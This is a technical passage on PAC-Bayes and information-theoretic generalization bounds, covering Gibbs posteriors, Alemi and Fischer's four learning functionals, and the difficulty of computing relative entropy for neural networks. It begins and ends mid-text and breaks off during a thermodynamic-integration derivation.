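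The bound applies to the average loss over weights drawn from the posterior, but engineers usually deploy a single network. Alquier also gives a version for a single draw, in which log(p(w)/q(w)) at the drawn weights replaces the relative entropy.

How should one choose the posterior to make Catoni's bound as small as possible? On the right side, only the training loss and the relative entropy depend on p, and together they are

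$$\langle\hat\ell(w)\rangle_p+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

This is the free energy, with the average training loss as energy and temperature T = 1/β, so the Gibbs distribution minimises it. Catoni's 2007 monograph on these bounds is subtitled "The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning". Because the free energy is part of a guarantee on new data, there is a reason to minimise it even without the analogy to physics.

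The minimum free energy is −(log Z)/β. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) therefore uses log Z as a computable substitute for the sum of training loss and relative entropy. A large Z means a good share of the prior already fits the data.

The relative entropy of a Gibbs posterior also has a graphical meaning. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) proves that

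$$\mathrm{KL}(g_\beta\,\Vert\,q)=\int_0^\beta\Bigl(\langle\hat\ell\rangle_{\gamma}-\langle\hat\ell\rangle_{\beta}\Bigr)\,d\gamma,$$

where g_β is the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature β and ⟨ℓ̂⟩_γ is its average training loss at inverse temperature γ. The integral is the area between the curve of training loss and its final level. In the lamp example, with the number of wrong entries as energy, the area under the whole curve from γ = 0 to 1 is 3.80 and the final level is 2.69, leaving 1.11 nats. If the loss falls quickly as the system cools, the area is small. If it stays high until the temperature is very low, few settings fit the data, the area is large and the guarantee is weak.

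#### The price of choosing the temperature

The best β is the square root of 8n(KL + log(1/δ)), which makes the last two terms of Catoni's bound equal. Substituting it into the bound gives back the square-root formula for L-bit models. With 60,000 examples, this β is about 5,900 for a 100-bit model and 57,700 for a 10,000-bit model. But β must be chosen before training, and the relative entropy is known only afterward.

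Alquier's remedy is to fix a list of candidate values, prove the bound for all of them together and then pick the best. A list of the 12 values 1, e, e², up to e¹¹ (just under 60,000) adds log 12, or 2.5 nats, to the relative entropy. Using the nearest candidate instead of the best value raises the bound by at most another 13%, provided the best value lies within the list's range. For the 100-bit model, the bound rises from 0.025 to 0.026. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* identifies two published results as incorrect because they leave out the increase that comes from optimising.

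### An exact gap for Gibbs posteriors

Aminian and colleagues replaced the inequality with an equality for Gibbs posteriors. They add to the mutual information a second quantity, the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). It is the relative entropy taken in the other direction, of the independent pairs to the trained pairs. The sum is the symmetrised information, written J here. Their theorem is

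$$\text{expected gap}=\frac{J}{\beta}.$$

The proof is short. Writing p̄(w) for the average posterior, the definition of J is

$$J=\Bigl\langle\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{data})}{\bar p(w)}\Bigr\rangle_{\text{trained}}+\Bigl\langle\log\frac{\bar p(w)}{p(w\mid\text{data})}\Bigr\rangle_{\text{independent}}.$$

The weights, taken alone, have the same distribution in both kinds of pair, so the two terms with p̄ cancel. What remains is the average of log p(w|data) over trained pairs minus its average over independent pairs. For a Gibbs posterior,

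$$\log p(w\mid\text{data})=\log q(w)-\beta\hat\ell(w)-\log Z.$$

The prior q depends only on the weights and Z only on the data, so both cancel in the same way. This leaves β times the gap, which is ℓ̂ averaged over independent pairs minus ℓ̂ averaged over trained pairs.

The theorem assumes a non-negative loss, but it does not require a subgaussian condition or independent examples. The posterior must be exactly the Gibbs distribution for that loss, and its temperature must be known.

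In the Gaussian-mean example with 100 observations and a prior of variance 1, Bayes' rule weights the average squared error by β = 50, because the negative log-likelihood contains half of each squared error. For Gaussians of equal width, J is the variance of the posterior's centre across datasets divided by the variance of a single posterior, which is 0.990 nats here. The gap is 0.990/50 = 0.0198, which matches both the direct calculation and the formula Aminian and colleagues give for this problem.

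Of the 0.990 nats, 0.344 are mutual information and 0.646 are lautum information. The 2021 paper's formulas for these two parts omit a factor of one half from their first terms, which would double the gap. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2022) restored the factor.

The lamp example shows the same agreement. A temperature of T = 1 on the number of wrong entries corresponds to β = 10 on the average error. The mutual information is 1.11 nats and the lautum information is 1.20 nats, so the gap is (1.11 + 1.20)/10 = 0.23.

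The 2022 paper also expresses J through a fixed distribution instead of the average posterior. This distribution is the prior reweighted by exp(−βℓ(w)), where ℓ(w) is the expected loss on new data rather than the training loss. The gap is the sum of the relative entropies between the posterior and this distribution in both directions, averaged over training sets and divided by β. In the Gaussian example, each direction contributes 0.495 nats. For lamps without favourites, every table has the same expected loss, so this distribution is the coin-flip prior. In other cases, computing it requires knowing the source of the data.

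So for Gibbs posteriors at a given temperature, more symmetrised information always means a larger gap, but this doesn't hold across temperatures. As β grows in the Gaussian example, the posterior narrows to a point and J grows without limit, but the gap approaches 0.02.

Combining the equality with the Xu–Raginsky bound removes the information altogether. J is at least as large as the mutual information I, so I is at most β times the gap. Inserting this into the square root and solving gives

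$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{2\sigma^2\beta}{n},$$

or β/2n for a loss between 0 and 1. For the lamps this is 0.5. If the lautum information is at least as large as the mutual information, as it is here, the cap halves to 0.25, close to the true 0.23. Raising the temperature of a Gibbs posterior therefore always lowers this cap on its gap, whatever the model.

### Low information does not make a good model

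A high temperature can also stop a model from learning. As Xu and Raginsky point out, a good model needs a low training loss as well as a small gap. A table of random colours has an average gap of zero but is wrong half the time. The copied table overfits more, but it predicts much better when each lamp shows its favourite colour 90% of the time.

The guarantee on the gap does not depend on whether the prior favours sensible models. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that transforming prior and posterior in the same way leaves a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap unchanged. Suppose we swap red and green in every entry of the copied table. The coin-flip prior and the relative entropy of 6.93 nats stay the same, but the new table is wrong about every training press, and about 82% of new presses if each lamp shows one colour more often than the other. Because the relative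 entropy is the same for both tables, only the training loss distinguishes them.

For Gibbs posteriors, Xu and Raginsky put the two requirements into one formula. Let w₀ be the best model in a countable set, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. The Gibbs posterior has the lowest free energy, so its average training loss is at most that of w₀ plus log(1/q(w₀))/β. Adding the cap on the gap gives

$$\text{expected loss on new data}\le\ell(w_0)+\frac{\log(1/q(w_0))}{\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2n}.$$

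The table evaluates the two added terms for 60,000 examples and a best model that takes 100 bits to specify.

| Inverse temperature β | Allowance for poor fit | Cap on the gap | Total above the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.277 | 0.002 | 0.279 |
| 2,900 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 60,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

At β = 250 the posterior can hardly overfit, but its loss may exceed the best model's by as much as 0.28. At β = 60,000 it fits the training data almost as well as the best model does, but the formula no longer rules out a large gap. The guarantee is best at the temperature where the two terms are equal. A better prior would improve this guarantee. If w₀ took only 10 bits to specify, the total at the best temperature would fall from 0.048 to 0.015.

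## Which four quantities did Alemi and Fischer propose to describe learning?

The guarantees above trade off two quantities, the training loss and the relative entropy between posterior and prior. Many networks also turn each input into an internal code, and Alemi and Fischer added two quantities to describe how good that code is. They call TherML "preliminary and speculative work" in the abstract on Google's research site.

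### World P and World Q

In a network that sorts photographs of animals, let x be a photograph, y its label, and z a short code that the network computes from x, often with some random noise. The symbol φ stands for everything in the outside world that determines which photographs and labels appear.

World P describes how these things actually arise:

1. The source φ produces n photographs with their labels.
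2. A training procedure turns this dataset into a posterior p(w|data) over the weights.
3. An encoder with weights w turns each photograph xᵢ into a code zᵢ, with probability p(zᵢ|xᵢ, w).

The designer controls the training procedure and the encoder, but not the source.

World Q is the simpler world that the designer would like. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Central Florida, Alemi called this kind of world "the generative model of your dreams". The code is drawn from a distribution q(z), then a decoder q(x|z) produces the photograph from it and a classifier q(y|z) produces the label. Any connection between photograph and label therefore comes from the code. The weights are drawn from the prior q(w), independently of the data.

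World Q does not describe any trained network, because a trained network's weights depend on its training data. Alemi and Fischer therefore treat learning as making World P as similar to World Q as possible, and they measure the mismatch by the relative entropy of P to Q.

Each world is a product of factors, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per factor. The term for the weights is the average of log(p(w|data)/q(w)). It is smallest when q(w) is the average posterior, and its value is then the mutual information between weights and data. Choosing every factor of World Q in this way leaves

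$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=I(w;\text{data})+\sum_i\bigl[I(z_i;x_i,w)-I(x_i;z_i)-I(y_i;z_i)\bigr]+\text{constant}.$$

I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, or how much one reveals about the other. The constant depends only on the source. This is a special case of a formula that Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues (*Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, 2013) proved for any pair of causal diagrams. They add up the mutual information between each variable and its direct causes, and the mismatch is this total for World P minus the total for World Q.

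The formula gives the designer four aims. The weights should store little about the training set. The code should depend little on the photograph and weights together, but reveal as much as possible about the photograph and the label.

### The four functionals

Because these informations depend on the unknown source, Alemi and Fischer replace each one with a bound that uses the factors of World Q, which the designer chooses or trains:

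$$
\begin{aligned}
R&=\sum_i\Bigl\langle\log\frac{p(z_i\mid x_i,w)}{q(z_i)}\Bigr\rangle, & C&=-\sum_i\bigl\langle\log q(y_i\mid z_i)\bigr\rangle,\\
D&=-\sum_i\bigl\langle\log q(x_i\mid z_i)\bigr\rangle, & S&=\Bigl\langle\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{data})}{q(w)}\Bigr\rangle.
\end{aligned}
$$

The angle brackets are averages over World P.

| Functional | What a small value means | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
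| Rate, R | The codes carry little information | At least the information that photographs and weights give about the codes |
| Classification error, C | The code predicts the label well | At least the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the codes are known |
| Distortion, D | The code is enough to rebuild the photograph | At least the uncertainty about the photographs that remains once the codes are known |
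| Relative entropy, S | The weights stay close to the prior | At least the mutual information between weights and training data |

All four quantities are upper bounds. R and S bound amounts of information that should be small, while C and D bound the uncertainty that remains. Subtracting C from the entropy of the labels thus gives a lower bound on the information that the codes contain about the labels. Lowering any of the four therefore strengthens a guarantee about World P.

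Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs, and the encoder's weights are fixed in advance, so S is zero. The table compares three codes, each with its best decoder and classifier. The entries are in nats per photograph.

| Code | R | D | C | R + D + C | Mismatch with World Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| The species | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
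| The number of the photograph | 2.08 | 0 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |

The constant code doesn't fit World Q because it leaves the connection between photograph and label unexplained. The other two codes fit perfectly and differ only in how much of the photograph they keep, so choosing between them requires knowing what the code is for.

### S as a measure of overfitting risk

Alemi and Fischer say of S that it "can measure our risk of overfitting", because it is an upper bound on the mutual information between data and weights. Their appendix gives the exact slack:

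$$S-I(w;\text{data})=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p(w)\,\Vert\,q(w)),$$

where p̄(w) is again the average posterior. This is the prior mismatch, so a large S may only reflect a bad prior.

Alemi and Fischer also show that S is an upper bound on how much information the weights can contain about the source φ. Keeping S very small therefore prevents a network from memorising its training set, but also limits how much it can learn about φ.

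Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, explain why information in the weights should matter for the training loss. They split the expected loss, summed over the training examples, into four parts:

- the noise in the labels, which remains even for someone who knows the source;
- the information about the source that the weights failed to capture;
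- the error from a network that uses its weights imperfectly;
- minus the information about the labels that the weights have memorised, beyond anything the source explains.

Memorisation is the only term with a minus sign, so on average a network can push its training loss below the noise in the labels only by storing labels, and it can store at most S nats of them. Achille and Soatto argue that learning the source takes a bounded amount of information, whereas memorising noisy labels takes an amount proportional to n. For a continuous source, the information needed to learn it does grow with n, but only logarithmically.

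They propose minimising the training loss plus a multiple β of the information in the weights. Like Xu and Raginsky, they replace that information with the relative entropy to a fixed prior, so the objective becomes C + βS. They also derive this objective, up to a constant factor, from a PAC-Bayes bound.

The lamp example shows what this objective does when the labels are pure noise. Suppose the code is the colour that the table gives for a lamp, and the classifier treats both colours alike and gives the table's colour its best-fitting probability.

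| Posterior | S (nats) | C (nats) | C + ½S | C + S | C + 2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| The Gibbs distribution at T = 1 | 1.11 | 5.82 | 6.38 | 6.93 | 8.04 |
| The copied table | 6.93 | 0 | 3.47 | 6.93 | 13.86 |

Each nat of classification error that training removes raises S by exactly one nat. Copying the colours is best when β is below 1, and learning nothing is best when β is above 1. At β = 1, the Bayesian setting, all three tie.

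The calculation is the same if each lamp shows a favourite colour 90% of the time, because the coin-flip prior doesn't depend on the favourites. A β above 1 then also blocks useful learning. The resulting table is wrong half the time, whereas copying would have been wrong only 18% of the time.

### A floor under the sum, and the optimal surface

Adding the four bounds and substituting the formula for the mismatch gives

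$$R+C+D+S\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)+\sum_i H(x_i,y_i\mid\phi).$$

The last term is the randomness left in the examples once the source is known. No model can reduce it, so the four functionals cannot all be close to zero. In the photograph example it is log 8, or 2.08 nats per photograph, and two of the codes reach it. The gap between the two sides is the total error in the designer's choices of q(z), q(x|z), q(y|z) and q(w), each measured by a relative entropy. The prior mismatch is the part of this gap that is included in S.

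Each choice of encoder, training procedure and World Q gives a value for each of the four functionals, and so a point in a four-dimensional space. For given values of C, D and S there is a smallest achievable R, and these smallest values form the optimal surface. With unlimited freedom in choosing the distributions, this surface is convex and made of flat faces. Real networks can represent only a limited range of distributions, so their surface lies further from the origin.

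To find a point on the surface, Alemi and Fischer minimise

$$R+\delta D+\gamma C+\sigma S.$$

The multipliers δ, γ and σ set how many extra nats of rate are worth accepting to reduce distortion, classification error or relative entropy, respectively, by one nat. (This σ is unrelated to the σ in the Xu–Raginsky bound.) In the photograph example with γ = 2, the species code has the lowest total at δ = 0.5, with 1.39, compared with 2.08 for the numbered photographs and 2.43 for the constant code. At δ = 2, the numbered photographs have the lowest total, with 2.08, compared with 3.47 for the species code.

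Setting all three multipliers to 1 minimises the mismatch between the two worlds, which was the original aim. Other settings depart from that aim, and the theory doesn't determine which setting is right, so Alemi and Fischer let the choice depend on the task. They also treat the slopes of the surface as counterparts of pressure and temperature and derive "laws" of learning from them.

Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *A Free-Energy Principle for Representation Learning*, proved that the surface for R, D and C is convex and stated that a similar proof covers S. They then set σ to zero for the rest of their work because computing with the posterior over weights is difficult. This removed S, the only one of the four functionals that Alemi and Fischer had offered as a measure of overfitting.

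### One objective, many training methods

Different weights reproduce objectives that researchers had introduced separately. The weight on R is always 1, so R drops out only as the other weights grow without limit.

| Method | What it does | Multipliers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | Fits labels with a single set of weights | δ = σ = 0, γ → ∞ | C |
| Bayesian neural network | Fits labels with a distribution over weights | δ = 0, σ and γ → ∞, σ/γ → 1 | C + S |
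| Achille and Soatto's objective | The same, with an adjustable penalty | δ = 0, σ and γ → ∞, σ/γ = β | C + βS |
| Variational information bottleneck | Predicts labels from a code that keeps little of the input | δ = σ = 0 | R + γC |
| Plain autoencoder | Compresses inputs and rebuilds them | γ = σ = 0, δ → ∞ | D |
| Variational autoencoder | The same, with a noisy code that stays close to a fixed distribution | γ = σ = 0, δ = 1 | R + D |
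| β-variational autoencoder | The same, with an adjustable weight | γ = σ = 0, δ = 1/β | R + δD |

Only two of the seven methods include S. The variational information bottleneck and variational autoencoders instead limit the information that a code holds about its own input. A network with simple codes can still store a great deal about the training set in its weights. Alemi and Fischer suggest adding S to these methods to control overfitting.

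S covers only the encoder's weights, because the decoder and classifier belong to World Q. In practice these are also networks, and engineers fit them to the same training set. The inequalities for C and D assume that neither depends on the training sample, so none of the four functionals measures what the decoder and classifier memorise.

The number of functionals also depends on the design of World Q. Alemi and Fischer describe a version in which the photograph leads to the code and the code to the label. In that version, a single functional V replaces R and D, and it bounds how much of the code comes from the trained weights once the photograph is known. Another version has no code, which leaves S and an energy U, the total negative log-likelihood of the labels. Together, S and U make up the free energy of a model from the first section. S appears in every version because each World Q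 makes the weights independent of the data.

In *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2023) also start from two causal diagrams and rederive the variational information bottleneck and the variational autoencoder. Their objectives don't include S, because they contain information terms for codes but none for weights. When the information between input and code appears twice with opposite signs, they warn against cancelling the two terms, because the bound on one trains the encoder and the bound on the other trains the decoder.

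### The best posterior and the best prior

With World Q held fixed, the objective is an average of R + δD + γC over the posterior plus σ times the relative entropy to the prior. This is the free energy of a model, with σ as the temperature. The best posterior is therefore the Gibbs distribution

$$p^*(w\mid\text{data})=\frac{q(w)}{Z}\,e^{-(R+\delta D+\gamma C)/\sigma},$$

where R, D and C are evaluated at the weights w. For Achille and Soatto's objective the exponent reduces to −C/β, so their β is the temperature on the total loss.

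Alemi and Fischer point out that this formula lets a designer sample weights instead of minimising S explicitly. One method is to run ordinary gradient descent on R + δD + γC and add random noise to each step, where the amount of noise sets σ. The designer then doesn't need a formula for the posterior, but can't get the value of S from the samples alone.

The formula holds for any prior, but the best one is the average posterior. Training a network on another training set from the same source would give a sample from it. Engineers do something similar when they fine-tune, continuing to train a network on their own data after it has been trained on a related dataset. Alemi and Fischer conclude that fine-tuning approximates using the best prior, and that this "presumably helps explain its broad success".

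In the bits-back example, the posterior for a single weight, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, had a relative entropy of 1.93 nats to its broad prior. If training on related data had supplied a prior with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.15, the relative entropy would have been 0.18 nats. This reduction is valid only if the earlier dataset doesn't contain the later one, because a prior must not depend on the training data. Alemi and Fischer did not test the explanation. Fine-tuning also starts from one set of weights rather than a distribution, so the comparison is only approximate.

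### The toy experiment

Alemi and Fischer tested their objectives on one artificial problem. A biased coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7 decides the label y. A number is then drawn from a Gaussian that depends on the label, and the input x is whichever of 30 equal bins the number falls in. They set the Gaussians so that the bin carries 0.5 nats of information about the label. The label has an entropy of 0.61 nats, so even a perfect classifier has about 0.11 nats of uncertainty per example.

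The training set had 50 examples, fewer than two per bin. By Achille and Soatto's argument, a network with zero training loss on the labels must have stored at least 5.5 nats of label noise on average. The experimenters measured every model against the exact distribution of the data, so random variation in a test set could not affect the results.

The code could take 30 values, one for each possible input. The model had 184 parameters:

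- 60 in the encoder and 60 in the decoder;
- 4 in the classifier;
- 30 for the distribution q(z);
- 30 that set the amount of random noise in the encoder.

Alemi and Fischer trained each objective for 10,000 gradient steps. Six of the objectives had no S term, including ordinary supervised training, the variational information bottleneck and the variational autoencoder. Seven included S, with σ between 0.01 and 1. They report that the model was powerful enough to memorise the dataset, and that limiting the code through R was not enough to prevent overfitting in the decoder and the classifier, which only the objectives with S avoided.

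This result shows little more than that a penalty on S can prevent overfitting in a small model. The paper compares the objectives using pictures of the learned distributions, with one choice of multipliers for each objective. None of the objectives included another common remedy, such as weight decay, so the experiment can't show whether penalizing S works better than a simpler penalty. It also used only one model and one dataset size, so it can't show whether S predicts how much a network overfits.

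The form of the noise also makes S harder to use as a measure. Alemi and Fischer took it from Achille and Soatto, who multiply each weight by a random factor whose logarithm has variance α. Achille and Soatto pair this noise with a prior proportional to 1/|w|, which has an infinite total and so cannot be normalised. The relative entropy is then −½ log α per weight plus an arbitrary constant. Training can still minimise it, because quadrupling α lowers it by 0.69 nats per weight whatever the constant is. But its absolute value is meaningless, and Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous under this prior.

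## Why can these quantities seldom be computed, and what is used instead?

Achille and Soatto's penalty contains an arbitrary constant because their prior cannot be normalised. A proper prior removes that problem, but the posterior poses a harder one. Relative entropy requires the densities of both the prior and the posterior at the trained weights. The prior's density can be evaluated because the prior is a chosen formula, but for ordinary training the posterior's density is unknown.

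### The missing densities

Mutual information is the hardest to compute, because the average posterior depends on the unknown source. It was easy to compute in the lamp example only because we can list all 1,024 possible training sets.

Replacing the average posterior with a fixed prior removes the unknown source. If the posterior is a Gibbs distribution, its density then has a known formula except for the partition function Z, an average over the whole prior. The smallest network in the experiments of *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* has 392,500 weights, so the number of points in a grid with only two values per weight would have more than 118,000 digits. Random draws from the prior don't help much either. At low temperature, only one lamp table in 1,024 contributes noticeably to Z, and in general the number of draws needed grows roughly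 like the exponential of the relative entropy. At 1,000 nats, that is more than 10⁴³⁴ draws.

Ordinary training does not produce a Gibbs distribution. With a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, it always returns the same weights on the same data, so the posterior is a single point. A continuous prior gives any single point probability zero, so the relative entropy is infinite. If a narrow Gaussian replaces the point, the relative entropy rises by 2.30 nats per weight each time the Gaussian's width shrinks tenfold, without limit. For training data from a continuous distribution, the mutual information is infinite too, as Bu and colleagues point out for any procedure that returns the unique minimiser of the training loss.

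Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the relative entropy finite but still too large to be useful. With 32 bits per weight and a uniform prior over all bit patterns, it is 8.7 million nats for the 392,500 weights. With 60,000 training examples, the square-root bound gives no information once the relative entropy exceeds about 120,000 nats.

Random starting weights spread the posterior out. But one training run provides only one draw from that posterior, and no value for its density.

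### Why samples do not settle it

Training thousands of networks and estimating the information from the results fails when the information is large, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. They considered methods that take N samples and return a number that, for any distribution, lies below the true mutual information with 99% confidence. With at least 50 samples, such a method will almost always return at most 2 log N + 5 nats.

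Their argument is easiest to follow for the relative entropy between two distributions p and q, when a method knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. We can replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the relative entropy of p to the mixture is at most log N. But with probability at least ¼, N samples from the mixture contain no draw from p, in which case they are distributed exactly like samples from q. A method that seldom overestimates the relative entropy for the mixture must therefore seldom give more than log N for q, even if the true value is far higher.

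For a network, each sample requires a new training set and a complete training run. With a million runs, one could certify at most 32.6 nats, and certifying 1,000 nats would take about 10²¹⁶ runs.

The theorem limits lower bounds on mutual information, but a guarantee against overfitting needs an upper bound. Samples can't provide that either. If the weights copied one continuous number exactly from the data, but only for one training set in a billion, the mutual information would be infinite, yet a million runs would probably not include a single such case.

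Alemi and Fischer suggested sample-based estimators as an alternative to S, including one that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof that this estimator needs only a moderate number of samples. They proposed estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, which worked in their experiments but guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. According to Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, the number of samples needed to estimate entropy accurately grows exponentially with the number of weights, so they use an estimate that includes an unknown additive constant.

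### Choosing a posterior that has a formula

Practical alternatives avoid estimation by using distributions with known densities. The simplest is a fixed prior. The relative entropy between posterior and prior, averaged over datasets, exceeds the mutual information by the mismatch between the prior and the average posterior.

The posterior still needs a formula. The usual choice is a Gaussian for each weight, independent of all the others, with its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. If the prior for every weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², the relative entropy is the formula from the Gaussian-mean example, summed over the weights:

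$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{s^2}-1+\log\frac{s^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right].$$

The sum takes a moment to compute, even for millions of weights. Training has to learn two numbers per weight instead of one and average the loss over random draws of the weights. The result is exact only for the noisy network.

A Gaussian with independent noise in each weight also misrepresents the Gibbs posterior when weights depend on one another. Suppose the Gibbs posterior for two weights is a Gaussian with correlation 0.99, so that raising one weight does little harm if the other rises too. The best independent Gaussian has only 2% of the Gibbs posterior's variance in each weight, and at T = 1 its free energy is 1.96 nats above the minimum. These excesses add up over many groups of related weights.

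Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, looked for a cap that doesn't depend on what training finds. They treated each mean as a signal and the noise around it as interference. If every weight has noise of variance σ², then K weights can carry at most

$$\frac K2\log\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats, the standard capacity of a noisy channel. When training also learns the noise and uses the ordinary Bayesian weighting, the cap is 0.45 bits per weight. For the network with 392,500 weights, that is 122,000 nats, slightly too many for a guarantee with 60,000 examples. The cap also assumes exact Bayesian inference and a model that describes the source correctly. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that their training did not perform exact inference, so they offer the link to the generalisation gap as motivation and not as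 a proof.

### Adding noise at every step

Another approach leaves the final distribution unknown and counts the information that enters during training. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent that adds fresh random noise to the weights at each step:

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta F_t+\xi_t.$$

Here η is the step size, F_t is the gradient computed from some of the training data, and ξ_t is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the d weights. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, assumed that the gradient is never longer than L. Someone who already knows w_{t−1} can learn about the data from w_t only through the gradient, and the noise blurs it. The random part of the step then has an average squared length of at most η²L² + dσ², and dσ² of this is noise. A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given variance, so one step reveals at most

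$$\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac{\eta^2L^2}{d\sigma^2}\right)\le\frac{\eta^2L^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats. The chain rule for mutual information adds these amounts over all steps, and the final weights can't reveal more than the whole path. The right-hand side no longer contains the number of weights.

A small bound requires a lot of noise. Take L = 1, a step size of 0.001 and 10,000 steps. If the noise variance equals the step size, a common choice according to Pensia and colleagues, the total is at most 5 nats. With 60,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this limits the gap to 0.0065. But in the network with 392,500 weights, the noise alone typically moves the weights a distance of about 1,980. All the gradient steps together can move them at most 10, so the network would learn almost nothing.

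Less noise means a larger bound. To sample a Gibbs distribution whose inverse temperature on the average loss is β, Langevin dynamics uses noise of variance 2η/β. Ordinary Bayesian inference corresponds to β = n, or 60,000. Each step can then add as much as 15 nats to the bound, so 10,000 steps can add as much as 150,000, which is too many for the bound to guarantee anything. The method also requires noise at every step, so it doesn't cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, whose only randomness comes from the choice of examples.

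Bu and colleagues later tightened the bound by counting information about single examples. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) pairs each training example with another that could have taken its place, and counts only the information the weights carry about which of the two was used in training. This is at most log 2 nats per example, even for deterministic training. For Langevin dynamics, the prior can be based on a guess, made from the steps so far, of which examples were used. The resulting bound was tighter than earlier ones in the paper's experiments.

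These sums can still grow with every step, although a process that has settled down learns nothing more. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, removed the dependence on training time. They considered Langevin dynamics with infinitely small steps, started from the prior. At the start the relative entropy is zero, so the free energy equals the average initial loss. The free energy can't rise afterwards, because the relative entropy between the current distribution and the stationary one never increases. At any later time,

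$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\Vert\,q)\le\langle\hat\ell\rangle_0-\langle\hat\ell\rangle_t\le\langle\hat\ell\rangle_0,$$

where p_t is the distribution of the weights at time t and ⟨ℓ̂⟩_t is its average training loss. The relative entropy is therefore at most β times the average initial loss, whatever the number of weights or steps.

With β = 60,000 and an average initial loss of 0.9, the relative entropy is at most 54,000 nats. With 60,000 examples, this limits the gap between training and test loss to at most 0.67. At much lower temperatures the bound gives no information. It also can't distinguish real labels from random ones, because an untrained network does equally badly on both.

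### Coding the weights

The bound for L-bit models applies to a deterministic network if its weights are rounded and encoded with a code chosen before training. At 4 bits each, the 392,500 weights take 1.57 million bits, or 1.09 million nats, which is nine times the limit for 60,000 examples.

Much shorter messages require setting most weights to zero. If 2% of the weights remain, the sender needs about 55,500 bits to list their positions and 31,400 bits for their values. The total is 60,200 nats, which gives a square-root bound of 0.71 on the gap. The bound covers only the compressed network, so it is useful only if that network still predicts well. It also depends on the code, just as relative entropy depends on the prior. Prequential coding avoids sending weights by transmitting the labels in batches and retraining after each one.

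### Infinitely wide networks

The density can be followed exactly through training for one family of networks, those with infinitely many units in each layer, which Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019) studied in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*. Such a network's output behaves as if it were linear in the weights. A fixed matrix Θ, the neural tangent kernel, determines how fast the predictions on the training examples approach their targets.

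Only the starting weights are random. They are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which serves as the prior. Training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps moves each starting point along a path determined by that point. Where the paths converge, the density rises by the same factor as the volume shrinks. After a training time τ, the relative entropy between the distribution of trained weights and the prior is τ times the trace of Θ (the sum of its diagonal entries), plus terms that stay bounded.

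The Gaussian formula explains this result in the simplest case, a model exactly linear in its weights. Training multiplies the error in each direction by e^(−τλ), where λ is that direction's eigenvalue of Θ. The standard deviation of the weights in that direction shrinks from 1 by the same factor, so the logarithm in the formula contributes τλ nats. Summed over all directions, one per training example, these contributions equal τ times the trace of Θ. If training reduces every error a hundredfold, the relative entropy is at least 4.1 nats per example, or 246,000 nats for 60,000 examples.

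The relative entropy is finite at any finite time but tends to infinity as training continues. The PAC-Bayes bounds then give no information, even though infinitely wide networks can generalise well, as Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi note. They also conclude that the mutual information tends to infinity, but the calculation does not establish this, because relative entropy to the starting distribution is only an upper bound on mutual information. Their appendix reverses this inequality.

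### Thermodynamic integration

Thermodynamic integration, a method from physics, gives the relative entropy for a Gibbs posterior without calculating Z directly. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) traces the method to the physicist John Kirkwood in 1935. Friel and Pettitt applied it to the evidence of statistical models in 2008.

Let U(w) be the total loss on the training set, and let b be an inverse temperature between 0 and the final value β. Write g_b for the Gibbs distribution at b, and Z(b) for its partition function. At b = 0 this distribution is the prior, and increasing b gradually turns it into the posterior of interest. Differentiating log Z(b) brings down a factor of −U and gives

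$$\frac{d}{db}\log Z(b)=-\langle U\rangle_b.$$

The density itself changes at the rate −(U − ⟨U⟩_b) g_b, so the average loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{db}\langle U\rangle_b=-\bigl\langle U\,(U-\langle U\rangle_b)\bigr\rangle_b=-\mathrm{Var}_b(U).$$

Cooling therefore lowers the average loss fastest at temperatures where the loss fluctuates most. The relative entropy follows from the definition of g_b:

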